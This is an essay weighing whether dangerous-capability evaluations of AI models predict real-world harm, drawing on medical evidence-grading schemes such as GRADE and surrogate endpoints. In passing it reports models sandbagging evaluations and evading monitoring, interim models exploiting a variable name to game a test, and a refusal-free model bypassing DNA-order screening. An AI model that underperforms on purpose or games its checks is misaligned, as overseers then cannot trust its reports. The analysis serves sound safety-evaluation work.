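# Grading the evidence that dangerous-capability tests of AI predict real-world harm

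## What it means for a dangerous-capability test to predict harm

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a computer system. Developers, who usually call such a test an evaluation, run it before releasing a model. They and some governments use the score to decide who may have the model and under what restrictions. The score doesn't directly measure how much harm will follow once people have the model, and whether it helps predict that harm depends partly on what "predict" means.

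### The Virology Capabilities Test

Several developers report results on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, which developed it, describes 322 questions on practical laboratory work with viruses, such as isolating them, altering their genes, growing tissue cultures and finding out why an experiment failed. The questions focus on methods that could be used for medicine or weapons and leave out openly hazardous material.

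OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, explains how the test is scored. Virologists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about one time in sixteen, and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand.

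The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1%, and current models score more than twice that. In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test, though SecureBio notes that experts often answer only a subset of the questions. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published the same month, reports a score of 58%.

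### Who uses the scores

OpenAI sorts its models into levels. A model rated High in biology could give a novice meaningful help in making a known severe threat. A model rated Critical could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human. OpenAI ran four tests for the High level on GPT-6 Astra, including the virology test, and four for the Critical level. With refusals counted as correct answers, the model passed three of the High tests. It passed none of the Critical tests, so OpenAI kept the High safeguards in place. In cybersecurity the same model did reach Critical, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports much stronger protections as a result. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened these protections further in November, after tests showed that the newer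 GPT-6.2 models help people find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI accepted that the limits would also hinder some legitimate security research.

Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

Governments are involved at several points. OpenAI previewed the capabilities of GPT-5.6 to the US government before launch and, at the government's request, released the model first to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's compliance framework for its risk assessments covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Scores also appear in arguments about legislation. When the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter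 asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported the appeal alongside the finding that AI systems outperform virologists on questions about laboratory procedure.

### From score to harm

Five things have to hold before a high score ends in harm:

1. The score reflects an ability that the model really has.
2. That ability helps a real user.
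3. A user with harmful intent obtains the help in spite of the safeguards, meaning refusals, filters and account bans.
4. The remaining practical steps succeed, from getting materials to using the product.
5. Harm follows that would not have happened without the model.

Researchers who study tests have terms for parts of this chain. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test, with other people, tasks and conditions. Predictive validity is the degree to which the score predicts a later outcome that the test did not measure, in this case real-world harm. A test can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a written driving exam may accurately measure knowledge of traffic rules but not help an insurer predict which drivers will crash.

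Construct validity can fail for mundane reasons. OpenAI retired a protein test in which the model had to say which of five candidate molecules would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know that exactly one always would, but OpenAI reports that some interim versions worked this out from a variable name in the test software. Anthropic is dropping a test of designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening, because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not yield a working virus and reject approaches that might. The virology test has no such known flaw, but it measures knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, treats it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Question sets of this kind are common. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually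 measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model documents it reviewed.

A model's knowledge also doesn't necessarily help a user. Anthropic had experts try to plan attacks with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had no refusal training. They found order-of-magnitude errors of scale and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such mistakes, while others carried them forward. An analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that models often gave novices wrong advice in a laboratory trial. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, write that their team now wants tools that test whether a model expands harmful capabilities, not only whether it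 knows biology.

Testers usually switch off at least some of a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so the score describes the model rather than the product people use. With its safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk set, according to SecureBio. When safeguards work, they prevent the harm that would have shown whether a forecast was right.

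An attacker who gets this far can still fail at the practical steps. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals reliably found a way past one commercial DNA-screening system, which was a top score on that test, but SecureBio judged the method inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out. Even a completed attack counts against the model only if the attacker could not have done the same with textbooks, a search engine or a hired specialist.

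To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model has the ability and each of the four remaining steps goes the attacker's way half the time. One attempt in sixteen then ends in added harm. If each step goes the attacker's way one time in ten, only one attempt in ten thousand does, even though the test score is the same. The steps are probably not independent, since a stronger model may give better advice and also make up for a user's clumsiness at the bench, so a modest gain in ability could raise several of the chances together. Because harm depends so much on these later steps, schemes for grading evidence rank it by how directly it bears on harm.

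### Four meanings of "predicts"

The weakest claim is that a model with a higher score is more dangerous than one with a lower score, by some unknown amount. SecureBio publishes a dashboard that compares models on its biology tests and combines the results into a single index. Showing that such a ranking also reflects danger would require several models, some measure of the help or harm that came from each, and agreement between the two rankings. Small gaps in score are not evidence for this claim. When Anthropic updated its software for running the virology test, Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%, so the two changed places. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful. A ranking by ability also cannot separate Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards and users.

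Release decisions mostly rely on a stronger claim, that a score marks a threshold above which a model is dangerous enough to need protection. On the same virology test, OpenAI uses a threshold of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while Anthropic treats any score at or above the expert average of 22.1% as notable. Both figures are based on how well virologists answer the questions, not on what people managed to do with models scoring above or below them. OpenAI says that setting thresholds for the newer Critical-level tests is difficult, and for three of them it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In cybersecurity, the threshold describes real acts. One of the two conditions in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. That is closer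 to harm than a quiz score, but somebody still has to judge whether a set of test results meets the condition. Evidence for a threshold would have to show that users gain materially more from models above it than from models below it, and how often it misclassifies a model. The recent models listed above all score far above both virology thresholds, so the thresholds no longer distinguish between them.

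A much more ambitious interpretation is that the score helps estimate a rate of harm, such as the number of serious attempts per year that will succeed because of a model. GPT-6 Astra's 55.78% is a share of questions. Converting it to a rate of harm would require knowing how many people try, what share of them get past the safeguards, and what share of those succeed. Inferring a rate from a test is unsafe even for everyday misbehavior. OpenAI warns that its deliberately difficult safety tests do not show how often a failure occurs in typical use.

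Unlike a ranking, a claim that a model causes harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model. A ranking could therefore be right even if the causal claim is false. For example, if the highest-scoring models also have the most users, they will appear in the most misuse reports even if they add nothing to what a search engine offers. An experiment can make the comparison for a task by giving some people the model and others only the internet. For an actual attack, investigators would have to reconstruct what the attacker could have done without the model.

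### High scores and low scores

Developers use high scores to argue that a model may be dangerous (ruling a danger in) and low scores to argue that it is safe enough (ruling it out). Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain why the second argument is weaker. Success on a task shows that the model can do it, but after a failure there is no principled way to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers have not found how to bring it out. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of memory flaw in an early cybersecurity test. When other researchers built better supporting software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several.

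Refusals lower scores too. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved laboratories, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that Rosalind scored 78.3% on one test of biological risk knowledge, while Astra scored 63.3%. OpenAI corrects for this by counting every refusal as a correct answer, which raises Astra's score on that test to 90%. Rosalind's score suggests that this correction somewhat overestimates how Astra would score without refusals, which is expected because the correction is a deliberately cautious bound.

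A model may also notice that it is being tested and hold back. GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's High-level biology tests, while one outside evaluator found large improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes the mismatch as a sign that the model sensed the evaluation and underperformed. This is a guess based on conflicting results, but OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra, in settings that pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without being detected.

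A low score needs evidence that the testers tried at least as hard as a capable attacker would, used a version of the model that does not refuse, and chose tasks that cover the routes an attacker might take. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon has drawn criticism on this point. The *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees with the conclusion but notes that it may depend on fewer than ten experts. The reviewers estimate that, on one RNA design task, the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

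If testers could meet that standard, a low score would be strong evidence that the model won't contribute to the harm, because users can't get an ability from a model that lacks it. A high score is far easier to trust but is weaker evidence about harm. It shows that the model has the ability, provided the test didn't leak and the grading was sound, but leaves open whether a user benefits, whether the safeguards hold, whether the practical work succeeds and whether the model made the difference.

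Companies often act without proof that a model is dangerous or safe. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help with weapons, and it released the model under stricter safeguards, according to a summary of its *System card* for that model. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for rating its ChatGPT Agent High without definitive evidence of risk. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes the threshold for helping people with basic training, and it treats the model as if it does. A High rating given without definitive evidence means that nobody has shown the model to be safe without the added protection. That is a good reason for caution, but it is weak evidence that the model will cause harm. Anthropic's policy has changed somewhat since February 2026. A summary of its first assessment under the new rules, *Section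 2*, describes less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall risk, which depends on safeguards and practical obstacles as well as the test score.

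## Schemes for ranking evidence, in medicine and in AI

Medicine has graded evidence formally for decades, and most of the schemes that researchers apply to AI tests borrow from it. These schemes grade different things. Some rank kinds of study. Others rate all the evidence on a single claim, judge whether a convenient measure can stand in for the outcome people care about, or classify a hazard. An AI model's score on a virology test can therefore rank fairly well as evidence in one scheme and poorly in another without contradiction.

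### SecureBio's hierarchy for biological risk

The scheme built most directly around dangerous-capability tests comes from SecureBio, which develops such tests. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* sorts evidence that AI raises biological risk into four tiers, with higher tiers closer to actual harm.

Tier 1 is theoretical argument. It includes reasoning from the failures of past bioweapon attempts, expert interviews, forecasting exercises, and analogies with fields such as programming, where AI is already useful. SecureBio credits these arguments with bringing the first researchers and money into the field, but doubts that they can persuade a skeptic or support a high-stakes decision.

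Tier 2 consists of tests, meaning anything that measures a model's ability on a computer. These range from multiple-choice questions on college virology to tasks in which a model must redesign the genome of a real pathogen, and SecureBio finds the genome tasks much more convincing. The talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* sorts tests into finer categories, from multiple choice through free-response questions to long tasks that the model must complete largely by itself.

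Tier 3 is the real-world uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do laboratory work with and without AI. SecureBio considers a large, well-run uplift study the most convincing evidence about success in the laboratory. When SecureBio wrote, it considered only one such study, by the research group Active Site, large enough.

Tier 4 is actual incidents and near misses. An attack made with AI help would be stronger evidence than any experiment, but investigators would still have to show that it would not have happened without AI. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help, which would make the AI's part hard to prove. Investigators took years over the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and over Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, even though they did not have to work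 out whether AI had helped.

Demonstrations, such as a transcript in which a model gives correct instructions, get no tier. SecureBio treats them as a way to present evidence from tests and trials, not as a substitute for it. A demonstration can prove that a model did something at least once, but whoever shows the transcript chose it, and the audience can't see how many other attempts failed.

The case for tests is mainly that they cost less than trials. SecureBio estimates that developing a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift trial with enough participants costs millions. Running an existing test on a new model costs a fraction of what developing it did. Researchers might manage a full trial once a year, far too slowly to cover every release. Epoch AI says that automatically graded question sets are the only tests whose numbers anyone can easily compare across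 companies and over time. SecureBio likens tests to the experiments on cells in a dish that drug developers run before they commit to trials in patients. It also hopes that a few good trials will show which tests' results correlate with trial results, and it calls such tests "correlates of uplift".

SecureBio has an interest in this conclusion, but it is frank about the weaknesses of tests and calls the link between test performance and potential for harm "poorly understood". Once a high score brings restrictions, a developer has a reason to keep the score down while the model's ability grows. The most realistic tests contain hazardous information, so their makers must keep them private and outsiders can't check them. A model's usefulness may also jump at a level of ability that can't be predicted from test scores, as happened when coding agents became good enough for everyday work.

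So the argument establishes that tests are good value for money, but not that they predict harm. NTI (2026), in its overview of an international working group on biological tests, says that a test may measure model capability, the effectiveness of safeguards or human uplift, depending on its design, but that none of these tests directly measures biological risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that most tests cover a single tool, whereas a real project might combine several AI systems, and that it is unclear whether the results under- or overestimate the risk.

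### How GRADE works

Many medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that an international working group has been developing since 2000. *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes the full method. According to Cochrane's *GRADE handbook* page, a newer GRADE Book will replace the handbook by the end of 2026.

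Reviewers first specify the patients, the treatment, what it is compared with, and the outcomes of interest. They then grade the evidence for each outcome separately. The same trials can give high certainty about deaths but less about strokes, because deaths are hard to misjudge, whereas a doctor who knows which patients received the drug may be quicker or slower to diagnose a stroke.

The starting level depends on study design. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a simplified version of the system, starts randomized trials at high certainty and all other studies of a treatment at low. A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike. When doctors or patients choose the treatment, the groups may differ in ways that statistical adjustment can't remove. Studies without a comparison group almost always drop to very low.

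Reviewers can then lower the level for five reasons, by one or two levels each:

- **Risk of bias.** The studies had flaws in design or execution, such as many patients dropping out.
- **Inconsistency.** The studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness.** The studies covered different people, treatments, comparisons or outcomes from those in the question.
- **Imprecision.** There were too few people or events to pin the effect down.
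- **Publication bias.** Studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared. A set of small studies funded by industry is a warning sign.

Results can look consistent when they are not. In one example from the handbook, trials of the painkiller rofecoxib appeared to have similar results for heart attacks. Reviewers then separated the trials by whether an outside committee had judged the outcomes. Patients on the drug had almost four times as many heart attacks as the comparison group in trials with a committee, but slightly fewer in trials without one.

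Reviewers may also raise the level of non-randomized evidence when the effect is very large, when a higher dose goes with a larger effect, or when the effect appeared even though any remaining bias would probably have hidden it.

The result is one of four grades of certainty. High means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate means that it is probably close but could be substantially different. Low means that it may well be substantially different, and very low means that it probably is. A randomized experiment on rats, used as evidence about people, would start at high and usually drop two levels to low for indirectness.

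Grading evidence with GRADE relies on judgment throughout, though it looks like arithmetic. Schünemann and colleagues describe two reviewers who see the same three borderline problems, but only one of them lowers the grade. In their view, GRADE's main merit is that people must state such judgments openly. They don't promise that everyone will reach the same answer.

GRADE treats expert opinion as an interpretation of evidence, not as a kind of evidence. Reviewers have to ask what the opinion is based on, which may be anything from a doctor's own patients to several trials. SecureBio, by contrast, puts forecasting exercises in its lowest tier of evidence. GRADE's approach is more useful here, because a forecast based on uplift trials deserves more trust than one based on a hunch.

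*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of methods for deciding which model or component should handle a query, applies GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty to AI benchmarks. It started claims that one approach outperforms another at low certainty, because researchers had chosen their own points of comparison, and every such claim finished at low or very low. The studies had directly measured the benchmark performance that these claims describe. A claim about harm that nobody measured would have to be downgraded further for indirectness.

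### Certainty and the strength of a recommendation

GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* reserves strong recommendations for cases where the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad ones, and calls for conditional recommendations where the balance is less clear. A recommendation can therefore be conditional even when the certainty is high. For example, good trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends the lives of patients with one type of advanced lung cancer by a few months, but a panel may recommend it only conditionally because the chemotherapy is also hard on patients. A panel may also recommend strongly against something on the basis of poor evidence.

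OpenAI's High rating in biology is a case of this kind, a precaution taken without high certainty of harm.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk analysts rate the knowledge behind an estimate as strong, moderate or weak, and judge the quality of the analysis separately. A careful team with little data can do excellent work and still end up with weak knowledge. Similarly, in many dangerous-capability tests, the testers do their job well but learn little about what will happen in the world.

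### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure something easier to observe in its place, called a surrogate. Blood pressure, for example, can be a surrogate for strokes. A dangerous-capability score is likewise a surrogate for harm, and medical researchers have worked out in some detail when to trust a surrogate.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out four conditions for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the real outcome, and the surrogate must be related to the outcome. The fourth condition, which is the hardest to meet, is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict that patient's outcome any better.

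The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example of a surrogate that failed. Patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors widely assumed the drugs would save lives. The CAST researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

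Extra beats were indeed linked to death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also affected the heart in ways that the count of extra beats did not reflect, and those effects killed people. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) uses the case to warn that a good surrogate has different properties from a good predictor. A measurement may predict very well which untreated patients will die and still mislead about what a treatment does to them.

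Applied to AI, Prentice's last condition would mean that once people know a model's score, nothing else about the model helps them forecast harm. That fails for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A test that bypasses the safeguards should give both about the same score, but their safeguards and users differ, so there is no reason to expect them to cause equal harm.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides surrogates into three classes and doesn't require every surrogate to meet Prentice's conditions in full. A *validated* surrogate has strong clinical evidence that it predicts a specific benefit, and it can support ordinary approval. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong scientific rationale but not enough clinical data. It can support accelerated approval, after which the company normally has to run a trial to confirm the benefit. A *candidate* surrogate is still under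 evaluation. The FDA lists surrogates for particular diseases and uses, so a measure it accepts for one drug isn't automatically acceptable for another.

By analogy, dangerous-capability tests are candidate surrogates for harm. There is a plausible account of how capability leads to harm, and for some tests a detailed one, but no body of outcome data links changes in score to changes in harm. Companies still use the scores much as drug companies use surrogates in accelerated approval, to make decisions before the outcomes are known. Unlike drug companies, they have no duty to find out afterwards whether the surrogate predicted the outcome.

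*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes evaluating health-care AI in stages that resemble the phases of a drug trial. It argues that some gaps between a benchmark and real use remain however good the benchmark is, so testers should state what they assume about those gaps.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Later work on surrogates uses a more practical test, which is whether the effects of many past treatments on the surrogate predicted their effects on the outcome. Statisticians call this trial-level surrogacy. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies it to AI products. When a team changes a prompt or swaps a model and the test score rises, it wants to know whether it can conclude that users will be better off or must first run an experiment on live users.

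Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people might make when they call a test valid:

- The test's grader agrees with human judges on single answers.
- The test ranks different models as people would.
- Within a single trial, the test captures the whole effect of the change on each user. This is Prentice's idea.
- Across many changes, a gain on the test predicts a gain for users.

Developers usually check the first two, but the decision to release a change depends on the last. Schultzberg proves that either of the last two can hold while the other fails completely. For example, suppose the surrogate accounts for the whole effect within every trial, but a higher value helps users in half the trials and hurts them in the other half. Prentice's condition then holds in every trial, yet a gain on the surrogate doesn't predict whether the next change will help.

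Estimating how a change's effect on a test relates to its effect on users requires a collection of past changes with both effects measured. Even then, measurement error makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In one of Schultzberg's invented examples, test gains explain 60% of the variation in real gains, but the figure calculated from the noisy records is 24%. His method corrects for this. When he applied it to 183 changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments from a news website, the relationship was weak even though both effects had been measured precisely. Under his rule, all 183 changes went to a live experiment.

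The weak result concerns headlines, so it is little evidence about biology tests. The method is more transferable, because it specifies the data needed to support a claim of predictive validity. However, a product team that is unsure can run the live experiment, which nobody can do with a biological attack.

### Grading hazards, attack techniques and studies of misuse

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances and activities by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. Group 1 is carcinogenic, Group 2A probably carcinogenic and Group 2B possibly carcinogenic, while Group 3 covers those the agency's experts can't classify. The experts weigh studies of people, animal experiments and evidence about biological mechanisms. The groups don't measure how much cancer something causes. Processed meat and tobacco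 smoking are both in Group 1, yet when IARC classified processed meat in 2015, the World Health Organization cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco. Readers could similarly mistake a rating of High or Critical for an AI model for a measure of how much harm the model would cause.

MITRE, a US nonprofit, keeps a catalogue called ATLAS of techniques for attacking AI systems and labels each technique by maturity. *Feasible* means researchers have made the technique work in an academic setting, *demonstrated* means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and *realized* means a real attacker has used it in an incident. ATLAS thus gives demonstrations a rank that SecureBio does not give them. The difference is reasonable, because a single success shows that a technique can work but reveals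 little about how much an AI model adds to a risk. The labels also mostly concern attacks on AI systems, whereas dangerous-capability tests concern harm that people do with them.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) offer a checklist for studies of the misuse of AI models that anyone can download. It is designed to assess marginal risk, the risk these models add to what already exists. A complete analysis identifies the threat, describes the risk without such models and the existing defenses, gives evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states its uncertainties and assumptions. They used the checklist to assess earlier studies of threats such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and disinformation, and concluded that the research was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk.

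That verdict gives limited support to either side of the debate. Kapoor and his co-authors did not conclude that the added risk was small in every case, and they noted that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed. They also reached their conclusion in 2024, before the larger uplift trials. The checklist is less dated, because a test score alone still can't show added risk.

| Scheme | What people grade with it | Ratings | What the top rating leaves open |
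|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's hierarchy | A kind of evidence | Tiers 1 to 4 | Whether AI made the difference |
| GRADE | All the evidence on one outcome | Very low, low, moderate, high | What to do about it |
| FDA classes | A stand-in measure for a particular use | Candidate, reasonably likely, validated | Whether the measure works for other uses |
| IARC groups | A hazard | 3, 2B, 2A, 1 | How many people it harms |
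| MITRE ATLAS labels | An attack technique | Feasible, demonstrated, realized | How often attackers use it and how much damage it does |
| Marginal-risk framework | A study of misuse | Six parts, each present, partial or missing | How large the added risk is |

### The objection to ranking by design

Ranking evidence by study design can mislead, because a small, badly run trial may be weaker evidence than a good test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten novices try a difficult laboratory task with an AI model and all fail. If each had a 1% chance of success and the model made no difference, all ten would fail 90% of the time. If the model doubled that chance to 2%, all ten would still fail 82% of the time, so the result barely distinguishes the two possibilities. Even if the model raised the chance to 5%, all ten would fail 60% of the time. A ranking by design would still place this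 trial, as a real-world uplift study, one tier above even the best test.

SecureBio accepts this objection to the hierarchy. It considers an experiment with ten friends and a rented laboratory hardly better than anecdote, and it warns that people may read a failed trial as "no risk" when the design could not have detected the risk. It reserves tier 3 for properly conducted trials, which answers the objection but leaves readers to decide what "properly" means.

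GRADE is more complete, because a study's design sets only its starting level of certainty. A trial with ten people would lose up to two levels for imprecision, and more if the participants didn't resemble likely attackers. Non-randomized evidence can also reach the highest level. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, in which 1.64 per thousand were hospitalized with bleeding and 0.85 per thousand with a perforated bowel. The study had no comparison group, but it gives high-certainty evidence of harm because these injuries hardly ever occur without the procedure. The same reasoning rarely applies to AI misuse, because people also commit fraud, break into computers and try to make poisons without AI.

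Even with GRADE, people can trust a study too much because it is called a trial. One reader complained in a letter about *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) that people often use the system to lend credibility to flawed studies. Others think GRADE gives non-randomized studies too low a starting rating. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's health research council (NHMRC), reports that a US public health task force has counted several non-randomized designs as strong evidence, and that researchers are still debating how GRADE should treat good observational studies in public health.

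A test can also be better evidence than a trial when the trial is old. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes how the World Health Organization recommended certain antibody drugs for COVID-19 after randomized trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that they reduced deaths. The omicron variant then replaced earlier variants, and laboratory experiments showed that the antibodies worked far less well against it. Nobody had tried the drugs on patients with omicron. The guideline panel decided that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs, largely because of the laboratory results. An uplift trial run with last year's AI model has a similar limitation, and a current test may be a better guide to what has changed.

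The difficulty arises partly because a tier combines how closely evidence relates to harm with how strong the evidence is. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, separates the two. It labels evidence by how directly it concerns such systems and states that the labels do not rank quality. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) uses two hierarchies for checking AI systems, one for whether a system works as its designers intended and another for whether it holds up in use. Either arrangement avoids having to rank a strong test against a weak trial on a single scale.

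*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) goes further and calculates how strong a result is. Red-team evaluations are tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. The paper uses the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a result is if the model is risky, divided by how probable it is if the model is acceptably safe. A ratio of 1 means that the result carries no information. Suppose a risky model gives harmful output to one prompt in a thousand and an acceptably safe model to one in two thousand. If 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set, produce no harmful output, the ratio is 0.77, so the result is barely evidence that the model is safe.

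Testing takes fewer prompts when harmful output is common. If the risky model fails on 1% of prompts, 138 prompts without a failure are enough to halve the odds that the model is the risky one, and 458 cut them to a tenth. A single failure in 520 prompts also points to the safer model, because the risky one should fail about five times. If the risky model fails less than about once in 70,000 prompts, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds.

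How well a procedure separates the two hypotheses matters most. Kaur imagines testers who would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by them is as informative as roughly 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-a-thousand case. If they would instead succeed against 90% of both kinds, a failed attempt would be no evidence of whether a model is safe. Regardless of design, a small study can therefore provide strong evidence and a large one none.

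This is the best answer to the objection, but it concerns harmful output, not harm itself. Even a test that almost perfectly separates models with an ability from those without it can't show whether attackers gain from that ability. A weak trial at least addresses that question, though poorly. Tiers help show which question a piece of evidence addresses, but they are a poor way to score a single study.

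### Schemes that nobody has checked against outcomes

A grading scheme implies that claims with higher grades will turn out to be right more often, but few people have checked this. In medicine, Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) compared grades with how well estimates held up as evidence accumulated, and found that the grades predicted stability poorly. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, and that nobody is ever likely to know.

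*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a newer scheme for AI, rates how well developers have engineered an AI agent for safety and reliability. It scores 40 features, such as whether the agent can run without limit, from 0 to 3 each. It records the strength of the evidence separately, from documentation alone up to independent testing, so that a feature a developer merely describes doesn't count the same as one somebody has seen working. An agent can't get past the second of seven "stripes" until its safety features have worked in actual runs.

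Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents, using code and documentation. When their AI judges were given the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the judges were given a different selection of evidence. Naik and colleagues state that they have not yet validated the levels, and propose a study to do so. Wilson and colleagues likewise leave it to future work to show that their proposed report card for AI risks is useful.

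SecureBio does not compare its tiers with outcomes either. The tiers are ordered on the assumption that evidence gathered closer to harm should predict it better. That is plausible, and CAST supports it, since counting deaths corrected a mistaken inference from heartbeats. But CAST could correct the mistake only because the researchers recorded each patient's treatment and whether that patient survived.

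## Why test results and harms are not recorded in pairs

Nobody keeps records for AI models like those the CAST researchers kept for their patients. Such a record would pair a model's test result with what happened once people were using the model. With enough of these paired outcome records, researchers could check directly whether dangerous-capability tests predict harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the link between test results and real harms as an unsolved problem, although a general international standard for risk assessment already calls for organizations to compare predicted outcomes with actual ones.

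### What a paired record would contain

Each record would cover one model over one period. It would need:

- the exact model version
- the test, the score and the conditions, such as which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and whether its refusals were switched off
- the safeguards in force while people used the model
- the number and kind of users, since ten incidents among a billion members of the public mean something different from ten among a thousand vetted biologists
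- the period
- the outcome, including near misses and the absence of harm, and how hard anyone looked for it
- a judgment of what would have happened without the model.

Test results depend heavily on the particular examples and prompts used, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but developers often leave out even basic details of their tests. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of trials. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but its testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers therefore can't work out how often a response was harmful, the rate that matters to users.

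Records need to cover models that caused no harm as well as those that did, because otherwise researchers could not tell whether the harmless models had scored any lower on the tests.

### Software flaws and the attacks on them

Computer security has records of roughly this kind. About 25,000 new software flaws were listed in 2022. Companies typically fix only around 15% of their open flaws in a month, so they need to know which ones attackers will use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), developed under FIRST, an international forum of security teams, gives each published flaw a daily score, which is the probability that someone will try to exploit it within 30 days.

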